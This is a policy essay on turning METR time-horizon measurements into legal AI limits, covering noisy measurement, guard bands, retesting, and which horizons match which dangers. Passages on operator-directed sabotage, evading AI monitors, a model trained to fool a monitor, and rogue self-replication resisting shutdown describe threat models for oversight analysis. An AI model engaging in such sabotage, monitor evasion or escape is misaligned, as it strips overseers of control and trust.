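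The **SAFE** draft comes closest to a government laboratory. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government standards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process as well as strong oversight, and Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on.

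SAFE is also the easiest of the four to connect to time horizons. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. CAISI could express the growth limit in hours of human time, but that limit would be open to Lewis's objection that nobody knows whether equal increases in a horizon are equal increases in ability. A fixed maximum horizon would avoid this problem.

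Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem, given the pace of AI progress. Writing a suite of month-long tasks, timing people on them and hiring evaluators could easily take much of that time, so a legislature that wanted a horizon limit would have good reason to fund the suite before passing the rest of the law.

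## Deciding whether a system is over the line when the measurement is noisy

Suppose a law sets a limit of 16 hours, and a tester who has followed every published rule measures an AI system's 50% horizon at 12 hours. With a different set of tasks of the same kind, the tester might have measured 7 hours or 30, so the result doesn't settle whether the system is under the limit. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for that figure as 5.3 to 66 hours.

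### How wide the intervals are

A confidence interval is the range of values that are plausible given a measurement. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It builds a resampled suite by drawing task families at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, then drawing tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way. It then fits the curve again to get a new horizon. After many rounds, METR discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of these horizons and reports the range of the rest. The interval therefore accounts for the chance that a different selection of similar tasks would have given a different result. Below, a system's true horizon means the one METR would find with an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

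The intervals below come from METR's note on the limits of the method (2026), METR's announcement of TH1.1 (2026), and Cotra.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, TH1 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 4.1 |
| GPT-5, TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
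| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |

METR's estimates normally have a fourfold range, about a factor of two in each direction. The range widens sharply when a model nears the top of the suite, as Opus 4.5 did on TH1 and Opus 4.6 did on TH1.1. In the note on limits, a METR researcher admitted to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's David Rein stressed that the Opus 4.6 result was "extremely noisy" in a post that Lee quotes.

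### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise arises because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6's log-odds of success fall by only about 0.41 each time a task doubles in length. If its true horizon is 12 hours, it should complete about 46% of 16-hour tasks, while a system exactly at a 16-hour limit would complete 50%. A tester would need about 370 unrelated 16-hour tasks for an even chance of showing that the weaker system was below the limit at the usual 5% significance level, but TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

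A rough formula links the number of tasks to the noise:

standard error, in doublings ≈ 2 / (b × √n)

The standard error is the typical size of a measurement error, b is the slope of the curve, and n is the number of unrelated tasks near the system's horizon, each attempted once. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is 3.64 doublings wide. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors if the errors follow a bell curve, so the standard error is about 0.93 doublings. The formula gives that figure when n is about 27, close to the number of long tasks in the suite.

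The suite's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, so a few related tasks can change a result substantially. METR found this when it recalculated horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6's skill at one narrow kind of work, making programs run better, seems to have added nearly five hours to its horizon.

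Saturation mostly affects the upper end of the interval. Opus 4.6 failed too few of TH1.1's tasks to set an upper limit on its horizon, so the upper end of 66 hours comes from extending the curve to more than twice the length of the suite's longest task. This is why METR warns about TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours. The longer tasks in TH2 should make higher measurements possible, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

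METR's bootstrap leaves out uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. Moss, whose own analysis also treats human times as exact, warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty to METR's calculation, and the intervals for individual models widened by 14%. The change was modest because errors that differ from task to task partly cancel out. In the same reanalysis, errors that run in the same direction on every task, and so don't cancel, shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although doubling times moved by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is more than the standard error for Opus 4.6.

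METR's harder tasks may have gone to its stronger contractors, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and even the doubling time could be wrong. Only METR has the data to check this. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning people to tasks at random and recording who did each task.

### Who bears the doubt

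Inspectors who check industrial products also have to decide from an uncertain measurement whether the true value meets a legal or technical limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), covers these decisions for items such as voltmeters and samples of waste water. It distinguishes the range of true values that the limit permits from the range of measured values that an inspector accepts. The two ranges can differ, and a decision rule specifies by how much.

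*Decision Rule Guidance* (2024), a handbook from the calibration equipment maker Morehouse Instrument Company, calls the gap between the legal limit and the tester's stricter limit a guard band. If the legal limit is 16 hours and the tester clears only systems that measure under 10, the guard band is six hours wide.

With no guard band, the tester clears every system that measures under 16 hours, a rule measurement specialists call simple acceptance. A system exactly at the limit has an even chance of clearance if errors in the two directions are equally likely. Simple acceptance is easy to explain, but it treats a 12-hour result the same way whether its interval is 11 to 13 hours or 5 to 66. The British accreditation body UKAS maintains in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simple acceptance cannot be a valid decision rule on its own. A legislature that wanted to use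 it would at least have to cap the uncertainty, for example by refusing any result whose upper bound is more than four times its lower bound.

The law could instead put the guard band below the limit, so that a developer has to show its system's time horizon is under 16 hours. This is called guarded acceptance, and the developer bears the risk of measurement error. Under guarded rejection, the guard band is above the limit and the regulator has to show that the time horizon is over 16 hours, so the public bears that risk.

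These rules trade off false clearance, which means ruling that a system is below the line when it is above it, against false capture, which is the reverse. Product testers call the risks of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), an international edition of the same guide, explains that inspectors can choose their acceptance limits to balance the two. The choice is political because it depends on how bad each error would be, and if the legislature doesn't make it in the statute, it will fall to the tester.

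### A 16-hour limit worked through

Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in whichever direction matters legally. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value, and another 5% fall more than that far above it. With Opus 4.6's standard error of 0.93 doublings, that distance is 1.53 doublings, or a factor of about 2.9. With the line at 16 hours, a tester can therefore show that a system is below it only if the system measures under about 5.5 hours (16 ÷ 2.9), and above it only if the system measures over about 46 hours (16 × 2.9). Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours, so the tester can't show which side of the line it is on.

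The table applies the three rules to two invented systems, one with a true horizon of 24 hours, which should be over the line, and one with a true horizon of 8 hours, which should be under it.

| Rule | Results that clear a system | Chance of clearing the 24-hour system | Chance of capturing the 8-hour system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | Under 16 hours | 26% | 14% |
| Developer must show it is below | Under 5.5 hours | 1% | 71% |
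| Regulator must show it is above | Up to 46 hours | 84% | 0.3% |

Two legislatures could both pass a "16-hour limit", yet one would in practice restrict systems measured at 6 hours while the other would allow systems measured at 45. The more permissive version would be impossible to enforce with TH1.1, because it requires results above 46 hours and METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable.

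Accepting a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a system is a convention. If we treat the interval for Opus 4.6 as a bell curve of probabilities around 12 hours, the model has about a one-in-three chance of being over the 16-hour line. Clearing it makes sense only if wrongly clearing a system is less than about twice as bad as wrongly capturing one. Clearing systems only when the chance is below 5% implies that wrongly clearing one is 19 times as bad. That could be reasonable for a system that might help someone build a weapon, but it would be hard to defend for an ordinary coding tool whose developer would only have to file an extra report.

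The bell curve is a rough assumption, because the Opus 4.6 interval is lopsided. Its upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while its lower end is the estimate divided by 2.3. If the tester kept these unequal margins and compared each system's interval with the line, it would clear systems under about 4 hours and capture those over about 32. The same problem arises in food and chemical testing. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* summarizes an example in which the legal limit for a substance is 2 nanograms per gram, and the inspector must be 95% sure that a sample exceeds the limit before rejecting it. The sample measures 3.3. If the errors are log-normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a scale of multiples, the inspector can reject only samples above 3.6, so this one passes. If they follow an ordinary bell curve, the cut-off is about 3.2 and the sample fails. A statute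 on time horizons would therefore have to specify the distribution of the errors as well as the 5%.

The rule would also have to specify which system's standard error to use. Weaker systems have narrower intervals because the suite has more tasks at their level. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5's standard error was about 0.54 doublings, and a tester who used that figure would clear any system that measured under 8.7 hours. But a system whose true horizon is 16 hours has a standard error more like that of Opus 4.6, so it would measure under 8.7 hours by chance about 17% of the time. The tester should calculate the guard band once, from the noise expected for a system at the line.

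A guard band covers only the errors that its designers include. The measurement committee assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every known bias, and METR's March analysis shows how much such corrections can matter. After adjusting for noisy human times and dropping the public tasks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. That is just under 5.5 hours, so the developer would have met its burden of proof with this estimate but missed it by a wide margin with the published one. METR warns against relying on the adjusted figure, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

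A statute could sort systems into three groups. Those with time horizons under 5.5 hours could be exempt, those over 46 hours could need a license, and those in between could face lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and retesting on a larger suite. The middle range spans about three doublings, so at recent rates the leading models would spend about a year in it.

### What more tasks would buy

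Adding more long tasks to a suite narrows the interval. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and Opus 4.5's standard error fell from 0.89 doublings to 0.54. Its interval included 16 hours on the old suite but ended at about 12 hours on the new one. A regulator with a 16-hour limit could not have said in December 2025 that the model was below the line, but could have said so in January 2026.

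By the rough formula, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. Starting from the noise in the Opus 4.6 result, the guard bands around a 16-hour line would shrink like this if the new tasks were unrelated and of about the right length:

| Long tasks in the suite | Standard error in doublings | Shown to be below | Shown to be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.93 | Under 5.5 hours | Over 46 hours |
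| 62 | 0.66 | Under 7.6 hours | Over 34 hours |
| 124 | 0.46 | Under 9.4 hours | Over 27 hours |
| 496 | 0.23 | Under 12.3 hours | Over 21 hours |

At METR's rates, timing people on the 465 extra tasks in the last row would cost about $1.5 million, which a government could afford. Inventing that many unrelated 16-hour tasks would be harder. The extra tasks also wouldn't remove an error that affects all the human times in the same direction.

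A regulator with only one limit could also skip the curve and count passes on tasks close to the line. With 30 unrelated tasks of about 16 hours, each attempted once, 10 passes or fewer would show that a system is below the line at 5% risk, and 20 or more would show that it is above. The count is no more precise than the curve, since on Opus 4.6's slope a system that passes a third of 16-hour tasks, just few enough to show it is below the line, has a horizon of about 5 hours. But results on much longer or shorter tasks couldn't distort the count. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, with a margin of 15 points either way. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because failing every task between two and four hours pulled the curve down. Under a one-hour limit, the curve would have put the model just below the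 line, while a count of its passes on tasks just above one hour would have suggested it was over.

### Why more runs buy less

Repeating the same tasks is cheaper than writing new ones, but it does little to reduce the standard error. GPT-5's results vary from run to run on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it passes half the time on those, about two-thirds of the variation in its results comes from differences between tasks and a third from differences between runs. Running each task six times instead of once reduces the standard error by about 15%. Running each task sixty times instead of six reduces it by only another 3% or 4%, while doubling the number of tasks reduces it by 29%. Nguyen and Fithian account for this in their statistical model by giving less weight to tasks that a system has attempted many times.

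The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates variation between questions from variation across repeated runs in its February 2026 guidance on statistics for AI evaluation. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tests on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On the first, a set of word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, scores differed less between questions but the models were less consistent on each one. Adding questions would improve precision most on the first test, while repeated runs would help more on the second. A regulator could measure both kinds of variation on its own test suite before deciding how to divide its budget between more questions and repeated runs.

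NIST also recommends models that estimate the difficulty of each question from the results of many AI systems. In its trial with 22 language models and three benchmarks, these models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model, which is of this type, would let a regulator get more information from the tasks it already has, but it also makes more assumptions that a developer could attack in court.

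### A fixed suite or all tasks like it

NIST distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. One system can clearly outscore another on the benchmark without enough evidence to tell which would do better on similar questions.

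METR's intervals are wider because they count the choice of tasks as a source of error. A statute could exclude that error by defining the horizon as the result on the official suite, much as a driving test examines only the maneuvers on its list. The remaining error would mostly be noise between runs. METR's move to new testing software gives some idea of the size of that noise, because METR ran five models on the same TH1 tasks in both systems. Opus 4.5 got 289 minutes in one and 270 in the other, o3 got 94 and 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 122 and 164. These differences imply a run-to-run error of about a quarter of a doubling, part of which probably comes from the software. With that error, a tester could clear systems that measure under 12 hours and capture those over 21, instead of using cutoffs of 5.5 and 46. Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes, would narrowly be cleared, although the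 noise between runs may be larger on a saturated suite.

A limit defined on a fixed suite of tasks would be much easier to enforce, and two testers would usually agree. But uncertainty about the choice of tasks would remain, even if the statute ignored it. A developer whose model happened to be bad at the official tasks would avoid a limit that should apply to it, and one whose model happened to be good at them, as Opus 4.6 was with RE-Bench, would face duties that might not be warranted. The fixed suite still seems the better basis for individual verdicts, provided the legislature allows for this uncertainty when it chooses the number of hours. A legislature that wants to be confident of catching 16-hour systems could, for instance, set the legal limit at 8 hours and apply it to the suite with a small guard band. The margin would then be the same for every developer, and nobody would have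 to argue about it in each case.

Courts have little settled practice to consult on any of this. In a companion draft open for comment until the end of March 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST noted that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### Testing until the system passes

If a developer can keep asking for new tests and needs to pass only once, the risk of false clearance rises above the 5% that applies to a single test. For a system exactly at the line, with fresh tasks each time, the chance of at least one pass in n tests is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 23% for five tests. The risk is much higher under simple acceptance, where the system with a true 24-hour horizon has a 26% chance of passing a single test and a 78% chance of passing at least one of five.

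A developer could get these extra chances without appealing. If it released an upgrade every two months and each one needed a test, it would have six tries a year, and one clearance might be enough to put a product on the market. It could also privately test twenty slightly different versions of a model on its own tasks and submit the one that scored lowest.

Retesting on the same tasks raises the risk of false clearance much less than retesting on new ones, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks and stays the same each time. With a run-to-run error of a quarter of a doubling, five tests on the same suite would raise the false-clearance risk for a system at the line from 5% to about 9%. But repeated use exposes the tasks, and a developer that believes the tasks were unfair will ask for different ones. A regulator needs spare task families for such appeals, but using them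 gives the developer a new chance at a false clearance.

The statute could limit developers to three tests and divide the 5% error allowance among them. A system would then need to measure under about 4 hours, instead of 5.5, to be cleared on any one test. Pooling the results would be better. Combining three independent suites into one estimate would reduce the standard error from 0.93 doublings to 0.54, and a combined result of up to 8.7 hours would clear the system. Each extra test would then help developers whose systems were well under the limit and make it less likely that a system over the limit was cleared by luck.

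Pooling works only if the tests concern the same system. A developer could change its model slightly after each failure and argue that earlier results no longer apply, so the law would have to carry those results forward unless the developer could show that the change had lowered the system's ability. A regulator who could order new tests until a system failed would wrongly capture more systems, so the statute should fix the number of tests before testing begins and count every result.

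## Which horizons correspond to which dangers

The right time-horizon threshold depends on which danger the law addresses. Even an exact measurement of an AI system's time horizon would give a legislature no reason to set the threshold at 16 hours rather than 8 or 80. METR has concentrated on AI that greatly speeds up AI research and AI that keeps itself running outside human control. Anthropic's safety policy adds AI that sabotages the organization using it. Setting a threshold for any of these dangers requires an argument linking the length of the tasks a system can finish to the harm it could do, and that argument is much stronger for AI research than for sabotage.

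### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, explains why AI research deserves special attention. If AI speeds up its own development, every other threat in the policy, including help with biological weapons, could arrive sooner.

METR's suites test software and machine-learning work, which is much of what AI researchers do. *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive recorded in February 2025, links the growing length of tasks AI can complete to AI that improves itself. Barnes said it wouldn't be surprising if that happened within two years. Her argument doesn't depend on any particular task length, so it doesn't provide the specific length that a legal threshold needs.

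METR came closer to naming one in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR defined the danger mainly as AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it. It then pointed out that reading, correcting and understanding an agent's code probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. People who still do all of that can't reach a tenfold speed-up:

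maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the original time that people still spend)

If checking takes 15% of the original time, the speed-up can be at most 6.7-fold. When METR's staff reviewed an agent's code in 2025, they thought the repairs would take about a third of the original time, which would limit the speed-up to threefold. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires people to stop checking most of the work. Whether they can do that depends on the agent's reliability as well as the length of its tasks.

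Coding is also only part of research. In a forum discussion of an argument by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant noted that if everyone spent half their time on other essential work, even instant coding would at most double output. Coding ten times as fast would multiply output by only 1.8. Another complained that faster coding let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

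Long horizons have not always made people faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The best agents at the time had 50% horizons of about an hour. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

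The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a model able to finish assigned work can also decide what work is worth doing. METR found in its November 2026 update that models were much weaker at tasks that need such judgment, and a horizon measured on well-specified tasks excludes such tasks.

### AI that works against its operators

An agent working inside a company could plant a flaw in the software that trains its successor, or alter the test results that people use to judge its safety. Neither act requires a long time horizon, because someone who already has access to the code might disable a check in a few minutes.

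Anthropic's threshold for sabotage risk covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The first two conditions depend on how a company uses the system, so a time-horizon test can't detect them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Opus 4 had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half.

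Task length does have some effect because it changes how easily people can catch the agent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes experiments in which a model worked on one problem while secretly solving another, and a second AI system monitored it. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were better at catching hidden work that needed many tokens or that the model often got wrong. A more capable model would probably find the same act of sabotage easier, leaving less for a monitor to notice. METR also found that models with longer horizons are better at evading monitors. But they are better monitors too, so a company that upgrades its agent and its monitor together may be no worse off.

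The chance that sabotage succeeds unnoticed depends heavily on the monitor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an act of sabotage takes a person an hour, the agent completes such tasks 80% of the time, and a monitor catches half of all attempts. If completion and detection are independent, the agent succeeds unnoticed 40% of the time. A much stronger agent that completes 95% of such tasks would raise that to 48%, while a monitor that catches 90% of attempts would cut it to 8%. If the sabotage needs ten separate acts and the monitor has an even chance of catching each one, all ten go unnoticed about once in a thousand tries.

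In one of METR's experiments, a small model trained directly against a much larger monitor learned to fool it. A horizon limit low enough to exclude every model capable of sabotage would also ban ordinary coding tools, so a legislature worried about sabotage would do better to regulate access and monitoring.

### AI that keeps itself running

Rogue replication is METR's term for an AI system acquiring the resources it needs, such as computers and money, maintaining them, and evading attempts to shut it down. Parts of this resemble tasks with a measurable length. A self-sustaining system would need to run a language model on software that survives hardware failures, and METR gives setting up such software as an example of a job that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

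METR's tasks end when the agent submits an answer, but an agent trying to survive on its own would have to keep operating indefinitely, against opponents such as fraud investigators and the police. METR expects that such an agent would need to be much more reliable, at much more complex operations, than its tests require. It notes that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and an agent that had to earn its own money would need to be good at that sort of work.

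The number of copies matters as well. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of surviving any given week, and each survivor sets up an average of 0.3 new copies a week. The population then grows by 4% a week (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), or nearly eightfold in a year. If investigators cut the chance of survival to 75%, the population shrinks by 2.5% a week and slowly dies out. The danger begins when copies are made faster than they are shut down, and that point could shift with the quality of law enforcement even if the system's horizon stayed the same.

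Very short horizons make rogue replication unlikely, because a system that can't finish a day's programming would struggle to build and repair its own infrastructure. No measurement yet connects any longer horizon to a particular chance that a rogue system would survive.

### Levels that developers and testers have named

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October of that year, introduced a checkpoint for models that could complete many kinds of programming job, each two to eight hours long, without human help. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic would consider that enough to conclude that it had not reached the more serious threshold for autonomous AI research. Reaching the checkpoint was a sign of progress toward that threshold and other dangerous capabilities, but did not mean that a model was dangerous.

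The definition lacks most of what a statute would need, including a success rate, a task suite and a statement of whose hours count. METR's figures can't establish exactly when models met it. At 50% success, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours in September 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about 70 minutes. A developer could have argued for any date from September 2025 onward.

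A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic's first policy had put models with precursors of autonomous replication into a higher risk class, while the new one reduced these precursors to a "checkpoint". The critic described the change fairly, but the checkpoint was a sensible use of task length as a screening test, because a short horizon is much better evidence of safety than a long one is of danger.

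On 24 February 2026, four days after METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy. The thresholds in the July 2026 version contain no task lengths. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The comparison is with the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

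Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding. A time horizon could serve as one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define the danger by its effects on research. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level for AI self-improvement at an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The test in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year is whether AI has accelerated progress substantially beyond its historical rate. These definitions describe the harm more directly than a time horizon does, but only the company can observe most of these effects.

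Thresholds based on replacing all staff may also come too late. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR thought that a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still be too short for either research automation or rogue replication. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and forecast a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To get the worst case, METR estimated the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons many times by resampling its data, assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable private model 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. It thought most ways of making the forecast would stay below 20 hours. It expected the 80% horizon to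 be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, or five hours at that upper bound.

METR was therefore not yet worried at 20 hours, and the report does not give a length at which it would be. The forecast also depended on OpenAI's assurances that the company knew of nothing that contradicted METR's results. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and by early March METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, close to what it had considered OpenAI's worst case for April.

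### The evidence from Anthropic

In 2026 METR looked directly for research acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

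Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

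Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. A court deciding whether a company had crossed an acceleration threshold would need the missing evidence, whereas outsiders could recompute a time horizon from published test results.

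The evidence also left room for disagreement about whether Anthropic had met its own threshold. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

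On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. They would be awkward under a law that restricted individual systems, because Anthropic had met its threshold without identifying a model that met it.

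In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra also showed that doubled progress may be nearly the same as METR's older criterion of a tenfold speed-up for researchers.

Models improve through both more computing power and better methods. In an example from Anthropic's policy, each contributes a threefold gain a year, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows threefold, better methods have to contribute the other 27-fold, which is three years' progress in methods at the old rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate.

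Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the simplest model is:

rate of discovery = constant × √(labor × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a twelvefold gain. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and the staff's estimate deserves the same suspicion as the programmers' estimates in the 2025 trial. The formula may also overstate how easily labor can replace computing power.

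If Cotra is right, the horizon evidence fits fairly well. METR judged in November 2025 that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for a tenfold speed-up. A year later, when the leading public models had horizons of about a 40-hour work week, one company's researchers may have had such a speed-up. That would put the threshold between 20 and 40 hours, but this estimate rests on one company and on figures from two different task suites.

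The growth of horizons gives less support. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, down from about four months in 2025, so horizons grew only about 1.1 times as fast as before. METR found that growth on the capabilities index, for all developers together, was 1.4 times as fast. Saturated task suites may have hidden some of the acceleration, and doublings may not be equal steps in capability. Still, a legislature watching only horizons would apparently have seen little change in the pace of progress.

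It would also have applied to the wrong models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest one jump in capability, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR publishes horizons only for released models, while the acceleration happens inside companies, which use their models before they sell them. Barnes argued in the 2025 interview that testing just before release comes too late for dangers of this kind. A horizon limit meant to catch research automation would have to apply when a company starts using a model internally.

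### A day, a week or a month

A 50% horizon of one working day is a reasonable threshold for ruling out some dangers. By METR's 2025 reasoning, systems below it are unlikely to automate AI research or survive on their own. They can still do harm if a company gives them sensitive access, since an agent like Opus 4.6, with a horizon of a day and a half, completes most hour-long tasks. A one-day threshold could determine when companies must log and monitor agents that work on their own training or security systems, but it would be a poor reason to ban a product.

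The evidence on research acceleration now points to a horizon of about one week, or 40 hours, and that figure can't be made much more exact. METR thinks the models of mid-July may already have crossed Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic dated its own determination to November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have roughly doubled between those dates. Even if everyone agreed that the danger began between them, the matching horizon would be uncertain by a factor of two, before counting measurement error. Nearly every measure of AI capability also rose during those months, so the timing doesn't show that 40 hours is special.

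A law could still use a threshold in this range to decide which companies must open their records. Developers with no system, internal or released, whose time horizon exceeds 20 hours could be exempt from an acceleration assessment. Other developers would have to give an evaluator the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, and any restrictions would depend on what the evaluator found.

A one-month threshold, about 160 hours, would come too late for research acceleration if the 2026 evidence is even roughly right. Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, or about seven months at the recent rate, and a company whose pace of progress had already doubled would be improving its models at that faster pace throughout. A one-month threshold might suit rogue replication better, because replication requires sustained and varied work. But a team of agents with week-long horizons could divide that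 work without any of them crossing the threshold.

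## Keeping the line useful while horizons keep doubling

In November 2025 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, so a legal limit of 40 hours would have been far above what any AI system on the market could do. A year later, by Faisal's account of METR's update, the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A number in a statute stays the same while AI systems improve, so a legislature has to decide in advance what should happen when they reach it.

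### The trend and its revisions

METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to horizons plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, using only models that had the longest horizon when they came out. Kwa and colleagues got about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Growth already seemed to be speeding up by August 2025, when ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

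METR's move to TH1.1 in January 2026 changed the estimated trend as well as individual models' horizons. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one (confidence interval 107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Both calculations used mostly the same models, but the new tasks lowered older models' horizons and raised newer models' horizons, which made the trend line steeper. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on either suite, though METR had to reuse its old figures for pre-2023 models.

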